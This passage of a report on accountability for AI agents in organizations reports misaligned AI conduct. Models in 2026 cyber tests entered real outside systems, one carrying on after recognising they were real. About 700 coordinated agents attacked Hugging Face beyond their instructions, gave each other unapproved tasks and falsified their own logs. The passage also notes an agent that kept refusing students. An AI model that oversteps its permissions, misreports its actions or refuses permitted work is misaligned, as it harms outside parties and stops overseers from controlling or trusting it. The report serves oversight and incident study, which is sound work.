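The researchers also expected faster reactions to go with a stronger feeling of control, but found the reverse. They suggest that a late, large correction may feel more like control than an early, small one. All the drivers came from one university's community and were between 23 and 36 years old, so the researchers treat the results as preliminary evidence for their method. Even so, a tester relying only on the drivers' ratings could have scored some of the slowest reactions highest.

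*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) examines how the number of options affects people's sense of responsibility. Its 274 participants watched videos from an automated delivery drone that ran into trouble on each of ten flights. The screen showed six actions each time, but a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the group. Participants had up to seven seconds to pick an available action or reject them all. On the last flight, every action led to a crash.

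People with only one available action felt less morally responsible than people in the other groups, and felt they had less influence on the crash and less knowledge. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly. Having a single option improved people's decisions because the AI had removed all the wrong ones, but cutting the options from six to two made no measurable difference to accuracy.

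The ratings for the drone's developer didn't change with the number of options, so people who felt less responsible did not simply pass the responsibility to the developer. It is less clear whether they passed it to the AI. The paper's abstract reports no change in the AI's share, but its results section reports a difference between the group with one option and the group with six.

People who had a choice felt more responsible even though none of the actions could have prevented the last crash, which suggests that the appearance of a choice can be enough to make someone feel responsible. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices" for this reason, and argue that these are not effective oversight. An organization that gave its supervisors two buttons that could not change the result might get people who willingly accept the blame, which is close to deliberately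 designing a moral crumple zone.

In the drone study, participants with one option deliberately rejected it in only 22 of 700 decisions, or about 3 per cent, which is close to the caseworkers' 2 per cent. However, those participants could not rescue the drone even by rejecting every action. The caseworkers have a real alternative, because reversing a flag saves a family's payment, but they mostly lack the time and information to use it. The drone study's participants also had no drone experience and faced no real consequences in the simulation, so professional supervisors might react differently.

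### From one driver to many supervisors

In all these studies, one person supervises one system and has nobody else to rely on, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to an office with four caseworkers, a data lead and a director. The weak connection between feeling in control and being in control probably holds there too, because a caseworker rarely learns what happened to a family, whereas a driver can at least see the road.

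Having several supervisors can also mean that nobody feels responsible enough to act, which psychologists call the bystander effect. Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, discuss AI systems that help doctors from several specialties choose a cancer treatment. In a German hospital, the attending physician, the medical director, the hospital or all of them may be responsible for a poor outcome, depending on the contracts. Bleher and Braun think a hospital can prevent the bystander effect if it manages the division of responsibility well. Their article is a philosophical argument and does not measure how strong the effect is among people who supervise AI.

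Dividing the work among caseworkers also divides the evidence of a common fault. If fifty confused files arrive at the benefits office each day, each of the four caseworkers gets about twelve and catches one or two, which she could easily take for isolated slips. Together they catch six or seven a day, all with the same cause, but only someone who compares their reversals would notice the pattern.

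A tester can plant fifty confused files on a day when the letters are secretly blocked, then wait to see whether anyone orders the letters agent to stop before the evening. The tester should record when each person first noticed something odd, whom they told, and what that person did. If each caseworker reverses a flag or two but nobody tells the data lead or the director, the caseworkers are supervising individual payments but nobody is supervising the name rule.

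## Reconstructing who decided what after an incident

If nobody stops the letters in time, an investigator has to work out afterwards who could have stopped them. The letters agent's log links the family's letter directly to the caseworker who left the flag in place. She was the last person to act, but she had little control over the mistake. To find the people who had more control, the investigator needs records that several organizations hold, and some may disappear before anyone asks for them.

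### Working back from the letter

The investigator can reconstruct the decisions in five steps:

1. Copy the logs, settings and messages before anyone repairs the system.
2. Put the events in order.
3. Follow the delegation chain back from the last act to the first human instruction.
4. Mark each point where a person or an agent went beyond their authority, and each point where a record is missing.
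5. Write down what each person knew when they made their decision.

The first step is to copy the system's current state, because repairs can destroy evidence. The integrator may restore the old name rule the same afternoon the family complains. If its software keeps only the current rule, nobody can rerun the family's file under the looser rule to check whether that rule caused the confusion.

Putting events in order can be hard when the records come from different companies. If the agents' logs use local summer time and the caseworkers' software uses universal time, a caseworker may appear to have approved a suspension before the scoring agent flagged the case.

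An investigator has to trace the data as well as the instructions. At the benefits office, the letters agent acted on the decision of the caseworker, who was doing reviews that the director had assigned. Tracing the instructions back from the letter therefore leads to the director but not to the engineer's name rule, because nobody at the office told the integrator to loosen it. Tracing the wages does lead to the rule. They went from a public register to the records agent, which applied the rule and added them to the wrong file, and then to the scoring agent and the caseworker.

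A single act can also follow several instructions at once. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, points out that an AI agent works under its developer's standing instructions as well as its user's request, and that other agents and the output of its tools can influence it too. Agents can also hire people through online labour platforms. In one listing Krook quotes, an agent asked for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi at the door of a club in Barcelona. If an errand like this did harm, the courier would be the human closest to the harm, but the instruction would have started with the user. The investigator should therefore keep tracing the instructions after reaching the first person in the chain.

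The investigator compares each act with the permission behind it to find where someone took more authority than they were given. If the contract lets the integrator correct matching errors but requires the office's approval for a new rule, the integrator exceeded its authority when it loosened the rule. When an act exceeds the permission given, nobody further up the chain ordered it, so the investigator should ask who could have prevented it.

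Someone is often responsible for a missing record, too. The settings entry for the scoring threshold doesn't include a reason, so the investigator should find out who was supposed to require one.

Investigators can easily misjudge what people knew, because systems change after an incident. If the integrator adds a warning about doubtful matches, anyone who opens the family's file next month will see a warning that the caseworker never saw. Her excuse of ignorance is much easier to judge if the office kept a copy of what her screen showed.

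### What the office must record beforehand

Most of this evidence exists only if somebody decided to keep it before anything went wrong. The benefits office would need at least the following:

| Record | What it helps to establish | Example at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| An identifier for each agent and each run | Which agent acted | The letters agent's run that evening |
| Who authorized each task or change, and within what limits | Whether an act went beyond its authority | The approval for the new name rule, if there was one |
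| Versions of models, prompts and rules | Whether the same file would produce the same result again | The name rule before and after the change |
| Messages and files that agents pass to each other | Where an error entered | The file that the records agent gave the scoring agent |
| What the reviewer saw, and for how long | What the reviewer could have known | The caseworker's screen and the time of her click |

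A log that names only "the records agent" would be of little use here, because the agent kept the same name when the integrator changed its rule. And if the vendor updates or withdraws its model, nobody can repeat the run even with the right prompt.

The identifying part of such a record can be short. *AICID* (2026), a proposal for labelling AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, specifies an identifier, the agent's name and type, its base model and version, the human operator linked to it, and references to its work.

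### Identifiers and authenticated delegation

An office can label its own agents however it likes, but if a chain of agents spans several companies, the other companies must be able to interpret those labels. Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and several groups of co-authors have proposed shared identifiers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes a unique identifier that links an action to an agent and to the agent's user, developers and deployer.

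*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) attaches the identifier to an instance of a system, such as one chat session, and compares this to identifying a particular Boeing 747 and not just the model of aircraft. The distinction matters when thousands of copies of one agent are running and only one of them did the damage. Identifying that copy also lets an organization stop it during an incident without switching off the others, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests.

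An identifier does not show that anyone gave the agent permission. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes that a user create a digital authorization that other parties can check. They could then verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for specific actions. People already do something similar when they let an app read their calendar.

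The limits on an agent's permission must also hold when it delegates to another agent. Suppose a purchasing manager authorizes an agent to spend up to €20,000 with approved suppliers, and that agent authorizes another company's agent to spend up to €5,000 of it on shelving. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review of access control methods, cryptography can prevent each delegation from expanding the permissions. The second agent then could not spend more than €5,000 or order from an unapproved supplier. Withdrawing permission is more complicated when two managers share an agent. One system in the review keeps the agent active as long as at least one independent chain of authorization is valid, so the agent may keep working for one manager after the other cancels a task.

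The person who gave the permission may not have had the authority to give it. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol in which the party dealing with an agent would check the agent's authority, each time it relies on it, against the same organizational record that governs human staff. That party would also check the limits on single transactions and on their total. Because the organization keeps successive versions of the record, an investigator could look up what the agent was allowed to do on the day in question.

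Perfect authorizations would not have prevented the suspension of the family's payment. The letters agent had permission to send letters, the caseworker to approve the suspension, and the records agent to read the register. An investigator with a complete record of these permissions could prove that each action was allowed and still not know why the office stopped paying a family that was entitled to the money.

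An authorization also cannot show whether the person who gave it understood the task. A manager may approve a list of forty permissions without reading it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that a model may help choose the scope of a permission, in which case the manager has approved limits that other software drafted. A stolen identifier is worse because it connects an act to someone who had nothing to do with it. To show that the manager understood the task, an organization would have to keep other evidence, such as what the manager saw on screen and whether the manager could say beforehand what the agent might do.

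### Naming the agent that caused a failure

Even with complete logs, an investigator still has to find where things went wrong. Reading logs is slow, so researchers have tested whether AI models can do it. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. People labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive error, and explained why. The resulting dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures.

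An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. When several errors meet this test, the earliest is the decisive one. Apart from this rule for choosing the earliest, the definition is close to the but-for test of causation.

The researchers tried three ways of using a model. It could read the whole log at once, go through the log step by step until it found the error, or repeatedly halve the log and choose the half that seemed to contain the error. At best, the model named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent. Reading the whole log at once worked better than going step by step for finding the agent, but worse for finding the step.

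These results are from early 2025 and newer models are much more capable, so the percentages are probably out of date. A more lasting limitation is that, under this definition, the answer is always an agent in the log. For the family's lost payment, the right answer would be the records agent, at the step where it matched the two families. This is useful to an engineer repairing the system. But the agent was following its rule, and the person who wrote the rule does not appear in that day's log. An investigator should start from the named step and ask about the people behind it.

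### The tests that Irregular built

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered outside companies' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The tests were supposed to be closed simulations, but the machines were connected to the internet. Irregular, a contractor that tests models for AI developers, had built the tests. Four of its customers have described what happened:

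| Company | Incidents in Irregular's tests | The company's account of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four, the earliest in January | A misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, and checks that both had missed |
| OpenAI | At least one | A misconfigured test environment and a misunderstanding with Irregular |
| Meta | One | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | Three, in May | Its testing partner has since changed its processes |

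*Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026) includes OpenAI's statement, and *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) includes Meta's. Two other incidents from the same months are easy to confuse with these. OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported that an Anthropic model took unauthorized actions in a test. The model was intentionally given internet access for that test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

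The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, and Anthropic writes that neither it nor Irregular knew this was false. It adds that both companies could have checked the connections beforehand, monitored the logs during the tests, or read the transcripts more carefully. A month later, Anthropic located the misconfiguration "inside a third-party evaluation environment". The two descriptions are compatible, but the later one puts more emphasis on Irregular.

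Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the public disclosures to one underlying issue that "originated from a single evaluation scenario". In that scenario, an engineering team gave an invented company a name that turned out to match a real domain. But Anthropic's July report describes three incidents in three different scenarios, and the target shared its name with a real website in only one. The issue common to all three could be the open internet connection but not the choice of name. An investigator therefore needs to find who was responsible for the connection as well as who chose the name.

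Irregular also doesn't explain the name clearly. It mentions "human oversight", says the real domain was not widely known, and warns that new domains can appear after a test has been designed. Woodward, an outside expert quoted by The Record, objects that these imply three different causes and that only one can have applied here. Who is responsible also depends on the cause. If the check was careless, the person who did it is responsible. If nobody could reasonably have found the domain, perhaps no one is. If the domain appeared later, the question is who should have repeated the check before each run.

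The most important missing record seems to be an agreement about whether the machines should have been online. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each test's setup with its customers. Without such a document, each side could assume that the other had checked the connection.

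The models' authority was also unclear. Irregular reports that the models' instructions included the addresses of the simulated target and did not tell them to go elsewhere. Anthropic reports that its prompt set no limits on where they could look. Whoever wrote the prompt therefore contributed to the incidents, along with Irregular's engineers. Anthropic thinks that clearly stating which systems were off limits would probably have prevented the incidents.

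Irregular explains that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps, and that ordinary alarms are of little help when the models are supposed to attack things. That is a fair excuse for missing an incident in the logs, but a much weaker one for not testing the connection before the first run, which would have required no knowledge of what any model might do. Anthropic also had the evidence, because in all four runs of its most serious incident, the model eventually recognized in its written reasoning that the system was real, and carried on.

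The models' behaviour makes it harder to blame only the contractor. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) argues that one misconfigured environment is a supplier management problem, whereas four separate losses of control would have been a model capability problem. Anthropic initially took a similar view of its own incidents, calling them closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September, it wrote that its checks before release had not warned it of "misalignment of this severity". It had looked for a cause in one model's training and could not identify a single one. The people who trained and checked the models therefore belong in the reconstruction, even though they did not connect anything to the internet.

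Anthropic also wrote that, in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture", it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Engineers use blameless postmortems so that people will describe their mistakes without fear of punishment. Anthropic's approach is a good way to accept forward-looking responsibility, but it does not settle who was at fault. Neither Anthropic's July report nor Irregular's account names the person whose job it was to check the connection. Some people did answer publicly for their companies, including Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo, who gave an interview for Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve*, and Heather Adkins, a vice-president at Google, who described her team's response. Their answerability does not mean that either of them made the decisive mistake.

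### Incidents that come to light late

A reconstruction can cover only the incidents that somebody has found. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The July report had dated the earliest incidents to April, so the fourth moved the earliest known date back by about three months. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and its own model, Claude, reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This search found no further case of similar severity.

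Outsiders may have to wait longer. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported that Irregular declined in early August to say whether other customers had had the same problem. Google confirmed its three incidents on 18 September, after a newspaper had reported them. Irregular had informed the developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Google made sure that the three affected organizations knew about the incidents, and they may have learned of them before the public did.

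The wait was longer in an Australian case. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government heard about it on 10 September, at least ten weeks later.

To judge a delay like this, an investigator needs to know when the agent acted, when the company had a record of the act, when a person first read the record, when someone understood what it meant, and when someone told the people affected. If nobody read the record until September, the fault lies with whoever should have arranged for someone to read it. If somebody understood it in June and kept quiet, that person is much more to blame. An investigator who has only the dates of the act and the notice can't tell which of these happened.

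Delay also makes reconstruction harder. A government office that deletes its access logs after sixty days would lose its own record of such a visit and have to rely on the company's. The company whose agent caused the incident would then control most of the evidence about it.

Anthropic's July report gives enough dates to separate the delay before the review from the response after it. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, had found the three incidents by the next day, and notified Irregular and the affected organizations on 27 July. Its staff acted quickly once they looked, so the main question about the earlier delay is why nobody had looked sooner.

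### METR's investigation of about 1,200 agents

The attack on Hugging Face shows how much work a reconstruction can take even when the company cooperates. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI invited two investigators from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. They worked at OpenAI for six days and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

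They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. To check how complete the transcripts were, they looked for the action behind each of 100 random messages. They concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing.

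The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but not for individual acts. The investigators needed the times of individual acts to put the agents' decisions in order, so they estimated them and checked their method against the exact times of 20 acts, which OpenAI had retrieved.

They could then follow assignments from one agent to another. One agent became a central coordinator and, in its active periods, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Other agents passed on parts of its assignments. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had at some point received work directly or indirectly from the coordinator.

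This delegation chain does not trace back to a human order. OpenAI's instructions required each agent to solve its own task by one specified method. The agents recognized that the attack was outside those tasks, but joined in largely to help the group. They widened their own authority on the message board by giving each other tasks that no person had approved. An identifier for each agent would have made the chain easier to trace, but a record of human permissions would have led only to an instruction that the agents were breaking.

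The records were not fully reliable. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, an agent had made the log show something other than what the agent did. The cases investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the period under investigation. By then agents had enough access that they could feasibly have altered the messages, though METR thinks it unlikely that they altered much. An earlier copy, on a system the agents could not reach, would have removed most of the doubt about the messages.

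Nobody could read all the transcripts, since many were millions of words or word fragments long. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, at an estimated cost of $400,000. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, including missing a large amount of data for one chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, the analysis failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The investigators used a newer model to read logs than the Who&When study did, but people still had to check its conclusions and could check only some of them.

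The investigators could not question the main model either, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but it also prevented them from rerunning the model under different conditions to see what would have changed its behaviour. A company can avoid this conflict by keeping a secured copy for supervised use by investigators.

METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI, the subject of the investigation, had influence over it. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that the report notes any other important removals. METR also admits that in drafting some parts of the report, it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, but it stands by its conclusions.

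The larger limitation is that the seven agreed questions were about the models, their instructions, the agents' behaviour and the test. None covered who at OpenAI had approved the test, who knew that isolated agents could reach the same storage, or who was watching while it ran. The effectiveness of the safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation was also outside the scope. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that a full investigation, including the causes in training and whether the planned repairs would work, could take weeks or months. Finding out whether a person had been in command would also require interviews with the people who set up and supervised the test, and the records of what they could see between 8 and 13 July.

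## Putting a named person in charge of the whole function

If tests and interviews show that nobody is in command of a function, the organization has to create the position, and naming someone is not enough. The director of the benefits office already expected to answer to the council for the letters but knew nothing about the name rule or the rushed reviews. The organization also has to decide what powers the person in charge will have, what that person must understand, and who will notice if the arrangement stops working.

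### Design responsibility

Thompson suggests addressing the problem of many hands by shifting the focus from responsibility for a bad outcome to responsibility for the structure of the organization that produced it. Searching for the people who designed a faulty structure often leads back to the original problem, because many people shaped it over many years and some have left. Thompson therefore proposes that the organization appoint particular people to monitor its structure from then on and either change it or recommend changes. If these overseers neglect the job and the organization fails again, it is clear whom to blame, even if many people contributed to the failure.

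He calls this "design responsibility". He thinks it requires new offices with no other task, and that an organization can't create it by adding a line to existing job descriptions. He admits that this remedy for the problem of many hands involves adding more people, though with more precise duties.

Overseers should be independent and knowledgeable, so that they cannot use pressure or ignorance as an excuse. But these two qualities can conflict. An overseer needs to know about bad habits that have not yet caused harm, and mostly learns about them through years inside the organization and from friends there, who are harder to criticise. At the benefits office, the integrator's engineer knows the most about matching names but would be reviewing their own rule. An auditor from the city council would be more independent but might need weeks to learn what a doubtful match looks like.

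### Lessons from three inquiries

The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 is one of three American inquiries from which Thompson draws lessons. One of its co-chairs later said it had named no culprits because a list of them would have split the commission. Thompson concludes that a commission so close to the political parties is not independent enough for this work. The commission did recommend putting one person, a National Intelligence Director, in charge of coordinating the agencies. According to Thompson, the new director never received enough authority over budgets and staff to do the job.

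The inquiry into the 2010 Gulf oil spill found that workers on the rig did not know who was in charge when it exploded. Several government agencies oversaw the drilling, and none had overall authority. The main agency had to both promote drilling and keep it safe, and Thompson thinks promotion would probably have taken priority even without the agency's corruption. The government later split that agency into three. Thompson would add a citizens' advisory council, because experts on an industry tend to share its outlook. Neither body would have authority over the other, so they would need a rule for which one prevails when they disagree.

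The inquiry into the financial crisis examined rating agencies, which banks paid to assess the risk of the securities they wanted to sell. A bank that disliked a rating could go to another agency. A higher body that checked every rating would repeat the agencies' work and might need an overseer of its own. Thompson prefers a proposal for an independent board to choose the agency for each new security. The board would judge agencies by their competence and record, and leave the ratings to them. The Senate adopted this proposal, but the final law omitted it.

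The benefits office could apply this idea by letting the council choose who checks the suspensions, since the director and the data lead both want savings. But Thompson calls his accounts illustrative sketches, and they don't show that overseers prevent disasters. An overseer who can only recommend changes is not in command, so the office also needs somebody to run the function.

### The UK Senior Managers Regime

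British financial regulation has tried naming individuals on a large scale. According to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government introduced the regime in 2016, when confidence in financial regulation was low after the crisis. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) looks after the safety and soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms behave. The main parts are:

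- **Approval.** A firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management role.
- **A statement of responsibilities.** This lists what each senior manager is responsible for.
- **A responsibilities map.** This shows how the firm divides responsibilities among its senior managers.
- **The duty to take reasonable steps.** Senior managers must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business meets the regulators' requirements.

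Senior managers can hand work to a supplier, but they remain responsible for overseeing it. To establish a breach of the duty, the regulator has to show both that a failure occurred and that the manager did not take reasonable steps.

### TSB's failed migration

The regime's treatment of suppliers mattered in the case of TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers. The bank still used the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell took it over, TSB hired Sabadell's IT subsidiaries, known as SABIS, to build and run a new platform. SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers, 11 of them for critical or important functions, and TSB had no direct contracts with them.

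According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was accountable for the migration programme and responsible for the relationship with SABIS. In October 2017, a report to the board warned that TSB still could not understand all the risks in SABIS's service, including those from its suppliers. Some services had already moved to the new platform and were having problems.

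On 5 April 2018, SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was confident the platform would be ready. Three of the four suppliers it considered critical had confirmed their readiness, and the fourth did so on 10 April. All but one of the confirmations mentioned unfinished tasks or tests. The PRA called them, to some extent, "forward looking statements of good intention or expectations". The board did not see SABIS's letter. On 17 April, Abarca attested to the board that SABIS was prepared, adding, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon."

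TSB moved its customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April, after which going back was practically impossible. The data arrived safely, but online, telephone and branch services failed. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took until December to resolve.

The PRA found that Abarca had relied too much on SABIS's letter. He had not checked whether SABIS had critically assessed its suppliers' confirmations, and had not made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after the earlier problems. The PRA set his fine at £116,600, or 15 per cent of his annual income from TSB, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled early. It did not find that he had acted deliberately, recklessly or dishonestly.

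The PRA confirms that TSB itself had to pay £48.65 million. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's note *First SMCR fine imposed for failed IT migration in 2018* (2023) divides this into £29.75 million from the FCA and £18.9 million from the PRA. TSB also paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*.

After the failure, the regulator could use the statement of responsibilities to identify who was responsible for SABIS, despite the 85 suppliers behind it, but Abarca still had not asked enough questions beforehand. The case also illustrates Thompson's tension between knowledge and independence. Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB, so he was unusually well placed to understand the supplier, but someone without that history might have found it easier to challenge SABIS.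 The PRA did not say that his old job affected his judgment, though it did find that TSB relied too heavily on SABIS because both belonged to the same group.

Abarca did not control everything. The board had delegated the final decision to one of its committees, and another senior manager was partly responsible for outsourcing. But Abarca had real power, and had played an important part in postponing the migration the previous year. The fine therefore looks fair, because the PRA punished him for failing to check what he could have checked, not for every fault in the platform.

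### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, the government and both regulators proposed changes to the regime, aiming to reduce its burden on firms by 50 per cent while keeping individual accountability. The first changes came from the regulators and cover statements of responsibilities and responsibilities maps, among other things. Most took effect on 24 April 2026, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review*. One of these changes gives firms more time to get approval for a temporary stand-in. Firms used to have 12 weeks to apply for approval and receive it. The law firm HFW explains that they now have 12 weeks just to apply, and the stand-in can continue until the regulator decides.

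Further changes need an act of Parliament. The government plans to let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. It would also repeal the detailed legal requirements for statements of responsibilities and leave the regulators to write their own rules. Firms had complained about having to update these statements for temporary delegations and other minor changes.

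The evidence for the reforms is stronger on costs than on benefits. HM Treasury concluded that several legal requirements add work without improving firms' governance or conduct, citing ten years of experience and responses to its consultations. Most of the organizations it lists as responding to the latest consultation are financial firms or their trade associations, which know what the paperwork costs but have an interest in reducing it. Some respondents warned that cutting too many senior management roles could leave gaps in accountability or overload the people who remain.

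A function that sends letters every evening needs more frequent updates about who is in charge than a bank's annual strategy might. If the person in charge of the letters agent goes on holiday, everybody in the office should know by that afternoon who can stop the agent. A shared calendar and a signed handover would be enough.

### Setting an AI agent's limits in advance

The Senior Managers Regime makes someone responsible for a business area but doesn't specify how that person should control an AI agent that takes dozens of actions an hour. Baum and colleagues propose that a principal, the person on whose behalf the agent works, should do much of this before the agent starts. The principal writes a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content:

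- the purposes the agent should pursue, and which of them matter most
- the limits on its actions, tools, data and contacts
- the values and duties it should consider when the rules don't settle a case
- the conditions under which it must hand the decision back to a person

The values and duties are the principal's distal reasons. At the benefits office, one of these might be that wrongly stopping a payment harms a family more than recovering money late harms the city.

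The agent then works without anyone approving each step. Afterwards, the principal compares the agent's record with the agenda and revises the agenda. For example, the research-group leader whose agent kept refusing students could notice the pattern by reviewing a week of refusals, and then give supervision a higher priority.

The process can fail at four points, shown here with examples from the benefits office:

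| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The principal leaves something important out of the agenda | No rule covers two claimants with similar names and the same date of birth | The principal |
| Translation | The system cannot turn the agenda into something the agent can use | The software can record "match" or "no match" but not "doubtful" | The provider |
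| Compliance | The agent breaks the agenda while it is working | The letters agent sends a letter that should have waited | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody properly compares the record with the agenda | The weekly review gets skipped | The principal, or the provider if the record is unreadable |

This division is useful, but the office has two providers, the integrator and the vendor, and the table does not distinguish between them. Baum and colleagues deliberately leave out cases with several principals, agents that negotiate with each other, and principals that are institutions, so their account fits the benefits office only once the office has made one person the principal. It is also a philosophical proposal that nobody has tested in a working organization.

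### Answering for a harm without being at fault

Baum and colleagues also propose that the principal be strictly answerable. If the agent causes a harm that the principal's role required her to guard against, she owes the people affected an explanation, whether or not she did anything wrong. She can justify what happened, excuse it, or reply that the harm was outside her role or that the agent did not cause it. If none of these responses applies, she can apologise. She is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse the harm.

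The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and nobody has that opportunity when a harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues reply with an argument from earlier work by Kiener, one of their co-authors. The principal had no chance to prevent that particular harm at the time, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions against harms of that kind when she wrote and revised the agenda.

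The reply works if all she owes is an explanation. It is a much less convincing argument for fining her, because a person may take every reasonable precaution and still be unlucky. Suppose two cities have identical rules, but only one has two mothers with similar names and the same date of birth. The official in charge there has to face an angry family, while her equally careful colleague doesn't. Baum and colleagues reply that a principal is answerable for harms within her role however the cases turn out. Luck can affect only whether she can justify or excuse what happened, and a gap she could not reasonably have anticipated is an excuse.

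People may not distinguish between answering for a harm and being blamed for it. A newspaper that prints the official's name may not mention that she did nothing wrong. Several firms told HM Treasury that the UK's rules on individual accountability already deter candidates from abroad, even though those rules punish only people who are at fault. An organization should therefore expect a principal to explain every serious harm but discipline her only if she neglected reasonable precautions. It should put this in her contract so that she doesn't have to rely on its goodwill.

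### Scapegoats, overload and paperwork

A named person with too little power becomes a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures she could not control. Baum and colleagues recognise that employers and regulators may restrict what a principal can put in her agenda. Their distinction between answering for an outcome and being blamed for it helps her a little but gives her no power. The better remedy is to match her duties to her powers before she accepts the job. If the director can overrule her on the number of caseworkers, the director should answer for rushed reviews, and the office should not claim that she is in command.

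It may also be impossible for one person to understand everything. TSB's board received 972 pages on whether to go ahead with the migration, and still didn't see the supplier's letter. Someone asking which tests were unfinished would have helped the board more than extra information. Baum and colleagues argue that a million explanations no human can read do not make an agent's behaviour open to inspection. They admit that a principal without good tools and enough time will fail. If a function is too complicated even for a principal who has both, the organization should simplify it or postpone using the agents.

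The most worrying objection is that written rules can create an illusion of control. Baum and colleagues concede that an organization could write an agenda and hold regular reviews without changing anything. They think their requirements make this easier to recognise but don't rule it out.

TSB also had plenty of paperwork. Its executives completed a detailed checklist, stored the evidence in an online data room and each signed a statement that their department was ready. According to the PRA, these statements were identical except for Abarca's extra paragraph about SABIS. The executives may have checked their departments properly, but a reader could not tell from the statements which of them had. The best protection is to test the arrangement with difficult cases and see whether the person in charge changes or stops anything.

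### Redesigning the benefits office

Suppose the council creates a new post, the owner of payment checks, and appoints a woman who used to manage the appeals team. The director still runs the rest of the office. The council also assigns one of its own auditors to monitor how the function is organized. The auditor doesn't report to the director or the owner, and spends the first month reviewing files alongside the caseworkers to learn the work.

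The owner has the following powers:

- She sets the scoring threshold, the review time and the number of caseworkers, within a budget that the council approves.
- She approves every change to the agents before the office uses it. The integrator's contract requires it to tell her about its own changes and the vendor's.
- She can refuse a savings target that would require rushed reviews, and the council settles any dispute with the director.
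- She can stop all suspensions without asking anyone. Payments continue in the meantime, so a mistaken stop costs the city some money but does not cost a family its income.

A trained deputy has the same powers when the owner is away. Neither can change the vendor's model, but they can refuse an update or stop using the model. These powers are far weaker than the dictator's in Braham and van Hees's theorem, because the owner cannot force every result she might want.

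She has to understand how the agents match families, which cases they confuse, how long a proper review takes, and what happens to a family that loses a payment.

She first has the records agent leave out any wage record whose date of birth does not match the claimant's. The office will miss some undeclared wages when a clerk has mistyped a date, but it will confuse fewer families. She also raises the threshold so that the agents flag about 240 payments a day instead of 400, and hires four more caseworkers. Each of the eight then has 16 minutes for a file, slightly more than the 15 that a proper review takes. The council has to accept openly that the office will save less money.

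Every Monday she receives a two-page summary:

| What she sees | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| All the caseworkers' reversals, sorted by reason | A fault that each caseworker sees only once or twice |
| The results of rechecking 150 random suspensions | Mistakes that the caseworkers missed |
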